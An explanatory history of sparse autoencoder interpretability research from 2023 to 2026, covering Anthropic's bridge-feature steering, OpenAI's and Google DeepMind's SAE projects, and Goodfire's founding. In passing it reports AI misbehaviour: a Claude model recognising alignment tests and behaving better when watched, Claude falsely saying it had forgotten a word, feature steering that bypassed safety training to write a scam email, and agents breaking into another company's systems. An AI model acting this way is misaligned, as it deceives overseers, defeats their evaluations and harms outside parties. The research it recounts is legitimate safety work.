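On a fixed computing budget, doubling the number of features therefore means halving the number of training steps. The researchers trained many small SAEs with different splits between features and steps, and found the best split for each budget. As the budget grew, the lowest loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the budget cut it by about the same percentage. The best number of features grew slightly faster than the best number of steps. The researchers used these trends to choose the length of the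 largest run and its learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the SAE.

Scaling laws make research spending much easier for a company to justify, because it can estimate what a bigger budget will buy before paying for it. But the laws predict the loss, and the researchers wanted features that people could understand. They had found that a lower loss tended to go with more interpretable features, but they had no direct measure of interpretability to optimise.

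Much of the work was engineering. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the researchers, explains that earlier SAEs could run on a single graphics processor. The new ones needed several, so the team had to work out how to split each SAE among them. The paper's 26 authors included people who built software to manage jobs across a computing cluster, shuffle huge sets of activations and display millions of features. This work is ordinary at an AI company, but a university lab would have struggled to staff it.

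### Checking what the features mean

The researchers tested each feature's specificity, meaning whether its concept is present when the feature is active. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, compare pieces of text with the feature's description and score the match from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). They scored about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which they had picked for being easy to describe.

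The text was nearly always about the Golden Gate Bridge when that feature was strongly active, but often about other bridges, monuments or San Francisco landmarks when it was weakly active. The other three features also became less specific when weakly active. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Aizi (2024) thought it was great that the method worked on a commercial model, but worried that naming features after the examples that activate them most might produce labels that fit only those extreme cases.

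It was harder to test whether the feature is active every time the concept appears. As a basic check, the researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active each time. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text.

Some features were much more abstract. One was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program, and on the same mistake in two other programming languages. It wasn't active on the same typo in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general spelling feature. It was also active when code divided by zero or passed text to a function that needed a number. The researchers concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code.

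Scaling Monosemanticity also tested whether the sparse autoencoder had just rediscovered individual neurons. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. On average, 100 random features were significantly easier to interpret than 100 random neurons.

The set of features was far from complete, however. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with about a billion working features, more than 80 times as many as their largest had. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They also thought the field needed much more efficient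 algorithms, so the main obstacle was partly scientific again after seven months of mostly engineering work.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports features for deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and flattery, but warns that a model can represent lying without being deceptive. Such features were to be expected in a model trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots. The paper states that the work does not show that any feature is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

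### Turning up the bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues steered with a feature to test whether the model used it in the way its label suggested. Like Cunningham and colleagues' edit to the sentence about Alice and Bob, this edit moved the activations along a feature's direction and left unchanged whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. But Templeton and colleagues changed one feature at a time, to a strength they chose, and did so at every token, including those in the user's question.

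Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its highest strength in the SAE's training data. A question about Claude's physical form has nothing to do with the bridge, so the feature's normal strength is presumably about zero and the edit adds the full amount. Claude normally answers that it is an AI and has no physical form. With the edit, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

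The three-feature example from earlier shows what such a large value does. The French text had activations (−3, 4), and the "dog" direction was (1, 0). If the highest strength ever seen for "dog" is 5, adding ten times that gives (−3, 4) + 50 × (1, 0) = (47, 4). An encoder then computes 47 for dog and −28.2 + 3.2 = −25 for French. ReLU turns the −25 into zero, so the French disappears. A real model has thousands of dimensions and its features overlap much less, so most of the original meaning survives a moderate edit. At around 100 times the maximum, though, Claude usually produced nonsense, such as the same token over and over.

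The researchers suspected they had to go beyond the natural range because they changed only one feature, whereas in ordinary text several related features are active together.

The experiment is good evidence that the label was right, because the researchers had named the feature by looking at texts where it was active and then tested it on questions where it was inactive. Other features behaved similarly. Turning up the code error feature made Claude invent an error message for a program that worked. When they set it to a strongly negative value, Claude ignored a real bug and gave the output that the correct program would have produced.

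In another test, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A language model can't do this on request, but Claude said that it had. When the researchers turned up a feature for inner conflict to twice its highest observed level, Claude revealed the word and said it couldn't forget it. However, turning up a feature for scam emails made Claude write one, which its safety training normally prevents. Anthropic pointed out that ordinary users can't edit the model like this.

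Older ways to steer a model took less computation. In one, researchers run the model on a few texts that contain a concept and a few that don't, subtract one set's average activations from the other's, and shift the model's activations in the direction of the difference. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with SAE features in seven cases where feature steering was already known to work. The simpler method did about as well in two cases and failed in the other five. They acknowledged that the comparison wasn't quite fair, because they gave the simpler method only one or two examples of each kind of text.

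### Golden Gate Claude

On 23 May 2024, two days after the paper, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. Anyone could talk to it by clicking a small picture of the bridge on Anthropic's website. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

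Anthropic wrote that its goal with Golden Gate Claude was to let people see the impact interpretability could have. It stressed that it had made a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, rather than prompting Claude to pretend to be a bridge or retraining it on new data. It took the demo down after 24 hours.

The software developer Simon Willison called the demo "absurdly fun and weird". He asked for a chocolate-covered pretzel recipe and got one that called for Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater and told him to let the fog roll in. A notice below the chat warned users not to expect reasonable answers. In a November 2024 interview with Amodei, the podcaster Lex Fridman said that people had quickly fallen in love with Golden Gate Claude and already missed it.

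Journalists mostly took the research seriously. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) presented it as a step towards AI that people could understand and control much more easily. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* had a playful headline but reported that the work was early and covered only a small part of what a model like Claude contains. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, thought it notable that Anthropic had used a model with real customers, because much earlier research had used models too small for practical work.

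The Golden Gate Claude demo was probably the most important part for investors. The 2023 paper would have meant little to someone who didn't follow the field, but the demo let anyone with a browser see a company change one specific thing inside a commercial product.

AI safety researchers were more divided. In *EIS XIII*, Stephen Casper (2024) called the paper's experiments brilliant but had begun to wonder how much of the team's agenda was practical safety work and how much was sophisticated "safety washing" to score points in the news, on social media and with governments. One reader replied that outsiders could do some of the missing experiments, but only a company could have done the scaling. Another thought the criticism was unfair because Anthropic had never called the problem solved. Olah had told the New York Times that many other challenges lay ahead.

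### Anthropic's motives

Safety best explains why Anthropic was doing this research at all. In the May announcement, it wrote that it had invested significantly in interpretability since its founding because it believed that understanding models deeply would help make them safer. The order of events supports this claim, though a company might say the same whatever its motives. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalled that the founders made interpretability central to the company's direction from the start. That was in 2021, when Anthropic had no product to make more reliable. Mission-motivated investors supplied much of the early money, but the founders chose to spend some of it on interpretability.

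The 2023 result explains the timing of Anthropic's decision. It gave Anthropic its first method worth scaling, and scaling it seemed to need mainly computing and engineers. Anthropic was also growing fast and could afford more of both. Concern for safety doesn't explain the timing, since Anthropic cared about it just as much in 2022. No grant from a donor between the two papers explains the decision better, although grants had supported a few of the 2024 authors earlier in their careers.

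Commercial hopes for interpretability were present from the beginning and became more specific. In 2023, they were limited to half a sentence about enterprise adoption. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for business customers that Anthropic published after the demo, suggests that interpretability could give them more precise control over a model's outputs, fewer made-up answers and an audit trail for regulators, especially in financial services. It also says that the techniques needed a lot more work before they would be practical.

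In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially to gain a unique advantage, especially in industries that have to explain their decisions. Mortgage lenders, for example, are legally required to give reasons, which they can't do if nobody understands the model making the decisions. He told rivals who didn't like this to invest more in interpretability themselves. The essay's main purpose was to get more people working on the problem before AI became too powerful, so the commercial threat was partly another argument for safety. The threat could only work, though, if competitors believed interpretability would make money.

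Anthropic was also recruiting. The May announcement ended with an advertisement for managers, scientists and engineers, and a reader of *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a round-up of reactions, remembered clicking on a feature in the online catalogue and getting a job advert. If engineering was the main obstacle, hiring engineers was part of the research plan, so recruiting was hardly a separate motive. It may still have been one reason Anthropic presented the results so attractively.

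Publicity is a much more likely motive for the demo than for the paper. Anthropic had spent months on the sparse autoencoders before anyone could know that one feature would be so funny. The demo had little scientific purpose, since the paper already contained the experiment. Anthropic filed the research under "Interpretability" in its list of news and Golden Gate Claude under "Product". In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Dario Amodei called the demo "kind of half a joke" but said it illustrated the method.

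Anthropic also wanted to reach governments. Its policy team helped the researchers write a two-page summary, which the company published with the announcement. This fits Casper's suspicion, but it also fits a sincere wish to inform lawmakers about the research. Anthropic did mix promotion with science in the announcement, boasting in the middle of its explanation that Claude had the best safety record in the industry. Good safety research is also good marketing for a company that sells itself as the safe choice, so it may be impossible to say how much of the budget each motive accounts for.

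### Testing the commercial promise

Anthropic came close to offering a product based on features. In June 2024, its head of developer relations told an audience of engineers that a few testers were using a steering API, which let their own programs find features in Claude and turn them up or down (Albert, 2024, *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*). Albert hoped to open it to more developers but didn't announce a release.

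On the sign-up form, Anthropic offered testers access to some of Claude's features, example code and possibly a chat channel with its staff. In return, it asked for feedback and encouraged them to share what they built. Testers had to agree not to use the service in production or in anything their customers would see, and Anthropic could withdraw it at any time. The service was a trial, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have turned it into a regular product. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* described it as a completely new way to control language models.

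Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet the week before Albert spoke, but the features came from the older Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE learns the directions of one model, so a company that sold steering would probably have to train and label a new SAE for every new model, and its customers would have to find their settings again.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) was a more serious test of steering. It measured how Claude 3 Sonnet's behavior changed when researchers steered it with 29 features related to social bias and politics. They tried each feature at nine strengths, from −20 to 20. At each strength, they gave the model two tests of general and medical knowledge to see whether steering had made it less capable. They used two other sets of questions to measure its social biases and political answers.

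For all 29 features, steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. If these numbers are multiples of a feature's maximum, as in the May paper, the setting of 10 that had made Claude claim to be a bridge was well outside the safe range. A customer who wanted a working assistant would have had to accept much weaker effects than the ones that made the demo famous.

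Within the safe range, some features had the effects their labels suggested. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. The most useful result came from a feature about considering multiple perspectives. At a strength of 5, it lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, with larger reductions for age (17%) and disability (7%), and the model answered the bias questions as accurately as before.

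Other effects would have been hard to predict. A feature for awareness of gender bias increased gender bias by 10%, perhaps because it made the model's output focus more on gender. It also increased age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't particularly active in text about age. The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, while an immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

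These side effects are a serious problem for a product. A bank that reduced one kind of bias might increase another without noticing, unless it tested for every kind. The researchers explained that they had labelled features by the text that activates them, and that a feature's effect on the output may not match its label. They concluded that steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes. But they had tested only 29 features out of millions, and a larger SAE might give cleaner results.

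In a small, preliminary experiment, the researchers also compared steering with prompting, which meant telling the model in words how to answer. On the abortion and immigration questions, prompting was about as effective and precise as steering. This bears directly on the business case, because Lightspeed's case for Goodfire rested partly on prompting being trial and error. Steering with features also took trial and error, and it required training an expensive SAE first.

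In the same November interview, Amodei discussed customers who were tired of Claude apologising too much and refusing harmless requests. A dependable steering tool would have been the obvious remedy, but he said it was still very difficult to control how models behave across the board. Goodfire had announced its seed round ten weeks before the October results, so its first investors decided when the public evidence for steering was still mostly Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

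## OpenAI's GPT-4 features and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, mid-2024

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a large SAE project within about ten weeks of Anthropic's May 2024 paper. Both companies had already been working on SAEs for months, so Anthropic's smaller result from October 2023 is much more likely to have prompted the projects than the May paper. Neither company gave a commercial reason for the work. By March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers had lost much of their enthusiasm for the method.

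### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) on 6 June, 16 days after Anthropic's paper. It describes a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens of text. The activations came from the residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model.

To control sparsity, they used a rule called TopK, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero:

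$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\right)$$

For the French text in the earlier example, the encoder computed −3 for dog, 5 for French and −1.4 for code. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the 5. Since k fixes the number of active features, the loss needs no sparsity penalty, which would push the 5 down to 4.95. TopK also saves trial and error, because researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of picking a value of λ for the penalty, training the SAE and seeing how many features end up active. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, regardless of how much meaning it carries, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal.

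OpenAI's researchers also reduced the share of dead features, which had been 65% in Anthropic's largest SAE and was up to 90% in their own without countermeasures. They initialized each feature's encoder direction to match its decoder direction and added a second loss that trained dead features to reconstruct what the working ones had missed. Only 7% of the 16 million features were then dead. That left about 15 million working features, more than Anthropic had got from an SAE twice the size.

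To measure what the SAE lost, OpenAI's researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction of them. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used for GPT-4. This loss is smaller than it sounds, because the last 90% of the compute improves a model much less than the first 10%. A more common measure gave the same SAE 98.2%, which makes it look much better than it is. That measure compares the SAE with deleting the activations altogether, and deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well.

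Gao and colleagues were also wary of explanations that only seem to fit. They described a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". OpenAI's earlier scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature responded to every use of "stop". Many of the GPT-4 features had no clear pattern, and OpenAI thought that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features.

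### The end of the Superalignment team

The researchers belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team never got close to that amount, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Most of them thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, who soon returned. One source said the problem had existed from the start.

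Sutskever and the other leader, Jan Leike, left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Kahn's article came out on 21 May, the same day as Anthropic's paper.

OpenAI published its most ambitious sparse autoencoder (SAE) result about three weeks after breaking up the team behind it. Gao and colleagues thanked a manager, David Farhi, for supporting them after Sutskever and Leike had left. OpenAI had paid for a very large SAE on its own flagship model, but it was dismantling the organisation that had asked for it, so the SAE is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders had decided to spend more on interpretability that summer.

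Some of the researchers also left OpenAI. William Saunders, who had managed four people working on language model features, resigned in February 2024. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists him at METR, which evaluates AI models. It lists Jeff Wu, who had managed the core researchers on the GPT-4 project, at Anthropic. Leo Gao was still doing interpretability research at OpenAI at the end of 2025.

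### More than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. OpenAI had trained its largest SAE on one point inside one private model. Lieberum and colleagues instead covered almost every point inside two smaller models that anyone can download, and added a few SAEs for two others:

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers with SAEs | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
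| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | All | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | All | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 3 | About 131,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 42 | 3 | About 16,000 and 131,000 |

The numbers in the names are the models' approximate parameter counts, in billions. In each layer of the first two models, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, the output of the layer's neurons, and the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens. They trained two sizes of SAE at each of these three places, which makes 408 SAEs across the two models' 68 layers. The main set also includes a few dozen extra SAEs at selected layers. They also trained versions with different levels of sparsity and released more than 2,000 SAEs in total.

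The Gemma Scope team wanted SAEs for every layer because researchers who study circuits have to follow a computation from one layer to the next. This coverage required a lot of computing and some 20 pebibytes of storage. The activations from one place in one layer of the 9B model filled about 100 tebibytes. Storing them on disk for up to 100 days cost at most about a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them, and the team could reuse them for many SAEs. Training one SAE at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk.

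The learned thresholds in Gemma Scope work through a function called JumpReLU. Each feature has its own threshold θ. A strength $z$ above it passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the encoder computes 0.4 for dog, 5 for French and −1.4 for code, and each threshold is 1. An ordinary ReLU would return (0.4, 5, 0), keeping the 0.4 for dog that is probably just interference. JumpReLU returns (0, 5, 0). Subtracting 1 from every value before applying an ordinary ReLU would also remove the 0.4, but it would reduce French from 5 to 4. JumpReLU's threshold determines whether a feature is active without changing the strength of those that are. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU also lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

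Lieberum and colleagues released all this openly in the hope that researchers who couldn't afford to train a full set would use it for more ambitious safety research. They also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their large SAEs on proprietary models, which made the results harder for others to build on. In that sense, the May and June papers shaped the case for Gemma Scope by leaving Google an opportunity to release SAEs that outside researchers could build on more easily.

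### Whether Anthropic's paper prompted them

Anthropic's May paper may have hurried OpenAI's project but can't have prompted it, because OpenAI could hardly have done the work in 16 days. The Superalignment team's *Transformer Debugger*, released in March 2024, already used SAEs to investigate small language models. Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote the GPT-4 paper, had written in 2016 about finding features with a sparse autoencoder, before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and six years before Conjecture's experiments. The GPT-4 paper takes its definition of a dead feature from Anthropic's paper, and two entries in its reference list have access dates of 21 and 24 May, so Gao and colleagues were probably still finishing it when Anthropic's came out.

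On 19 April 2024, a month before Anthropic's paper, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of the Google DeepMind team's two main goals. That same month, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Smith et al., 2024) presented an earlier design that also separated a feature's presence from its strength. Google DeepMind would very probably have released something like Gemma Scope even if Anthropic had published nothing in May. Anthropic's success might have helped the team get so much computing approved, but that is a guess.

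Anthropic's earlier work influenced both teams much more. Gao and colleagues used the SAE from the October 2023 paper as their baseline and followed a method for measuring the gains from more computing that Anthropic had described in its Transformer Circuits Thread in April 2024. Google DeepMind modelled its update on Anthropic's monthly ones and used it to report which of Anthropic's tips had worked. One trick for reviving dead features did worse than the older method until the team modified the trick. In December 2025, the team looked back on its SAE research and counted its first six months from the October 2023 paper.

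The question about philanthropy therefore moves back half a year, to the 2023 work that the two companies followed. Donors helped fund that work through Cunningham's group, which was partly supported by grants. Their contribution was probably the smaller one, since the companies built mainly on Anthropic's method and kept up with its later improvements.

### What the companies hoped to gain

Neither company stated a commercial motive. OpenAI hoped that the features would help it monitor and steer its models in the short term, and that interpretability would eventually give people good reason to trust powerful AI. Its announcement doesn't mention customers or products, though a company that sells access to its models would profit from steering them better. The OpenAI team had also started out working on safety, under leaders who thought superhuman AI might threaten humanity.

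Google came closer to marketing. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, a post for developers, presented Gemma Scope alongside other new Gemma releases and described it as a way to learn how to build "more understandable, accountable, and reliable AI systems". In their announcement, Lieberum and colleagues hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. Google gives the Gemma models away, so popularity among researchers would bring it goodwill and familiarity rather than direct sales. Although that isn't a business plan, it may have helped the project internally.

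Critics have wondered whether Google DeepMind's interpretability team has to prove its worth to the company. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the researchers answered that they have a lot of autonomy and choose their work for its long-term impact. Employees would be unlikely to say anything else in public, but the order of events supports their answer. They spent most of 2024 on a method with no clear use and became more practical only when it disappointed them. *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, a list of the team's posts, includes a job advertisement for applied interpretability research, by which the team means work on present-day uses such as monitoring for misuse.

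### Grants and training programmes behind the teams

Donors had helped train a few of these researchers, but there is little evidence that either company recruited its 2024 team through grant-funded programmes. The clearest case among the ten people who wrote the Gemma Scope paper is Neel Nanda, whose independent research Open Philanthropy had funded. OpenAI's nine authors included one of the company's founders and several long-standing employees. The best-documented hire from the MATS mentoring programme is Hoagy Cunningham, who went to Anthropic instead. Another participant remembered him working on SAEs at MATS in 2023.

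Outside researchers contributed more through conversation. Gao and colleagues thanked 19 people for discussions, including Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who had both received grants, and several Anthropic researchers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thanked Sam Marks, whose postdoctoral work Open Philanthropy helped fund, for finding an error in a derivation. Glen Taggart's discovery of a similar improvement at about the same time also gave them confidence. These contributions improved the companies' papers, but both projects would have gone ahead without them.

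Google DeepMind's links to grant-funded researchers grew later. Callum McDougall, a former grant recipient who had co-written Anthropic's May 2024 paper, was first author of the Gemma Scope 2 paper. By December 2025 the team also included Josh Engels, previously at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Bilal Chughtai, previously at the safety organisation Apollo Research, according to the author list in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025). They joined too late to explain why Google paid for the first Gemma Scope. Google's spending also helped researchers on small grants, who could now use its SAEs to study Gemma 2.

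### Testing SAEs on harmful prompts

By early 2025, the team wanted to know whether SAEs were useful for anything besides producing features that people could read. They tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised with a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*.

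The standard tool for this is a linear probe. It multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights $\mathbf{w}$ and adds a constant $b$, and a high result means "harmful":

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$$

The SAE version does the same with the strengths of a small set $S$ of features:

$$s_{\text{SAE}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) + b$$

Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompts, because training can adjust all its weights to fit them. They thought the SAE probe would do better on unfamiliar ones. If a few features represent concepts such as danger and violence, a probe limited to those features can't rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

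The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, which included new jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts were designed to look harmful, for instance by asking the model only to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. A probe scores 1 if it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on the test prompts.

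The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where it had been expected to do better. The researchers suspected that Gemma Scope had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained the SAEs further on conversations, which closed about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. It scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than the probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE was discarding some relevant information.

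The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of training prompt responded to question marks, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. The researchers removed this clue and others like it, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was a little unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) had found a month earlier that simpler methods could spot such flaws too, and that SAE probes seldom beat ordinary ones on a wide range of datasets.

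Smith and colleagues based their decision to give fundamental SAE research lower priority on more than a single disappointing test. Other groups had also found that SAEs worked poorly for steering models and for making them forget dangerous knowledge, and the few successes were mostly in contrived settings. The team speculated that the field as a whole had put too much into this research. They continued to use SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour, and said others should keep improving them.

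### The defenders' replies

Marks thought the experiment was valuable but tested the wrong thing. It tested whether a classifier works better on new data when it relies on a few concepts. That could be false even for an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts, so such an SAE might not produce a better detector for new jailbreaks. He also argued that a linear probe isn't interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it found. If so, the probe's better performance suggests that people need interpretability less often than they thought, which is worse for the field than a problem with SAEs alone.

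Nanda replied that the harmful intent result was only one of several failures that had changed his mind. He said SAEs also missed features and blended concepts, and that if they were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". He would have accepted a slightly lower score than the linear probe's, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept inside the model.

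Another reader defended SAEs by arguing that a model might represent harm slightly differently from the researchers' labels. A linear probe learns the labels, so it does better on any test based on them, even if an SAE has found the representation the model uses. The reader suggested that a fairer test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. This seems to me a valid criticism of the test, but it doesn't show that SAEs would pass the fairer one.

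Marks hopes features will help in cases where nobody has the data to train a probe. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If gender and profession always go together in the training data, those examples can't separate them, but a researcher can look through the features, find the ones for gender and switch them off. Marks admitted that deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well on this task. A sceptic in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

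### Gemma Scope 2 and the team's position in 2026

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave up its aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. It now starts from a concrete safety problem and tries the simplest method first. The researchers thought they had made significant tactical mistakes in 2024 by judging SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction error, since nobody knew how useful a slightly lower error was.

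Their favourite example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than an SAE. This kind of steering takes little compute, but in 2024 Templeton and colleagues had found it weaker than steering with features in most of their comparisons.

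Four days later, Leo Gao disagreed with the retreat in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that researchers were still making progress towards full understanding, and pointed to OpenAI's recent work on finding simpler circuits. He defended that goal more than he defended SAEs. Nanda had already told Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

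Google DeepMind nevertheless released a much bigger set of SAEs on 19 December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It adds transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a layer computes, and tools that follow features across several layers. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind also promised a chat version of every SAE, which the first release had mostly lacked. According to Endigest, a site that summarises technical blogs, the release required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the original.

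The team had lowered the priority of research on SAEs themselves, but McDougall and colleagues explained the release of Gemma Scope 2 as a response to a surge of work by others that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex tasks. Many of these researchers could not have trained the SAEs on their own, and the team could meet their demand without believing that SAEs would transform the field.

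Doubts about the method continued. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, as Conjecture had in 2022, and found that they recovered only 9% of the features. Conjecture had recovered almost all of its features, so the recovery rate evidently depends a great deal on how researchers build the artificial data.

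The companies have nevertheless kept paying for interpretability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 every leading AI company had a team trying to work out what its own models were doing. The report followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, wrote that week that checking models' alignment was getting really hard and would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones.

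## Goodfire's founding and $7 million seed round, 2023 to 2024

Goodfire's founders were planning an AI safety company before any of the big interpretability results of 2024 came out. Its investors committed later, probably after Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs, and the lead investor cited such results as a reason for investing. Two of the seven venture firms in the round invest partly to make AI safer, but Goodfire could probably have raised the money without them.

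### Leaving RippleMatch and DeepMind

Eric Ho co-founded RippleMatch, an AI recruiting company, in 2016. By the end of 2023 it had raised about $80 million, and roughly a tenth of the Fortune 500 were customers. Dan Balsam was its founding engineer and later led its AI work.

Balsam described how he and Ho came to leave RippleMatch on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The episode, *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), came out two days after Goodfire announced its seed round. The speed of AI progress had startled him around the time ChatGPT appeared. He was adding generative AI to RippleMatch's product and found it hard to engineer with a black box. RippleMatch cared a lot about bias in hiring, for example, but couldn't guarantee that a language model was unbiased, so it could hardly use one for some tasks. As he caught up on the research, he decided that nothing was worth working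 on except reducing the risks from AI. Ho came to the same conclusion around the same time, and they handed in their notice within a week of each other.

Balsam therefore had a commercial complaint and also feared what AI might do. He became convinced of the danger while trying to understand the technology he was selling. Contrary Research, which profiles startups, adds that Balsam approached Ho about the opportunity for startups before Ho wrote anything publicly.

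Tom McGrath, the third founder, made his plans separately. He had joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and come to love interpretability there. He left unsure what to do next, so he joined South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for people deciding what to work on. People kept asking what interpretability was good for. McGrath thought that it was probably good for a lot and that starting a company was the best way to find out.

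Sources disagree about when McGrath left DeepMind. Contrary Research says he left for South Park Commons in March 2024. In MATS's short profile, *Thomas McGrath*, he writes that he was at DeepMind until late 2023, and he also gave 2023 on the podcast. Late 2023 is almost certainly right, and March 2024 may be when he joined South Park Commons. Either way, he left before Anthropic published its features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

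McGrath had independently written a document setting out many of the ideas that Ho and Balsam were discussing for an interpretability business. Ho and Balsam were talking to many interpretability researchers, and someone put them in touch with him.

### Eleven ideas for a company

On 14 December 2023, Ho (2023) posted *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* on LessWrong. He wrote that he had left RippleMatch because he was concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. He listed eleven kinds of company that might help, including ones that would test language models, attack them to find weaknesses, monitor them in use, protect people from AI scams, and hire experts to label training data.

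Interpretability software was tenth on the list. Ho imagined selling it to researchers, to speed up their work, and to companies that needed strong explanations of their models' behaviour, perhaps because a regulator would one day demand them. The software would probably be open source, and customers would pay for security and support. He thought it was "quite early" for interpretability research. The post doesn't mention sparse autoencoders.

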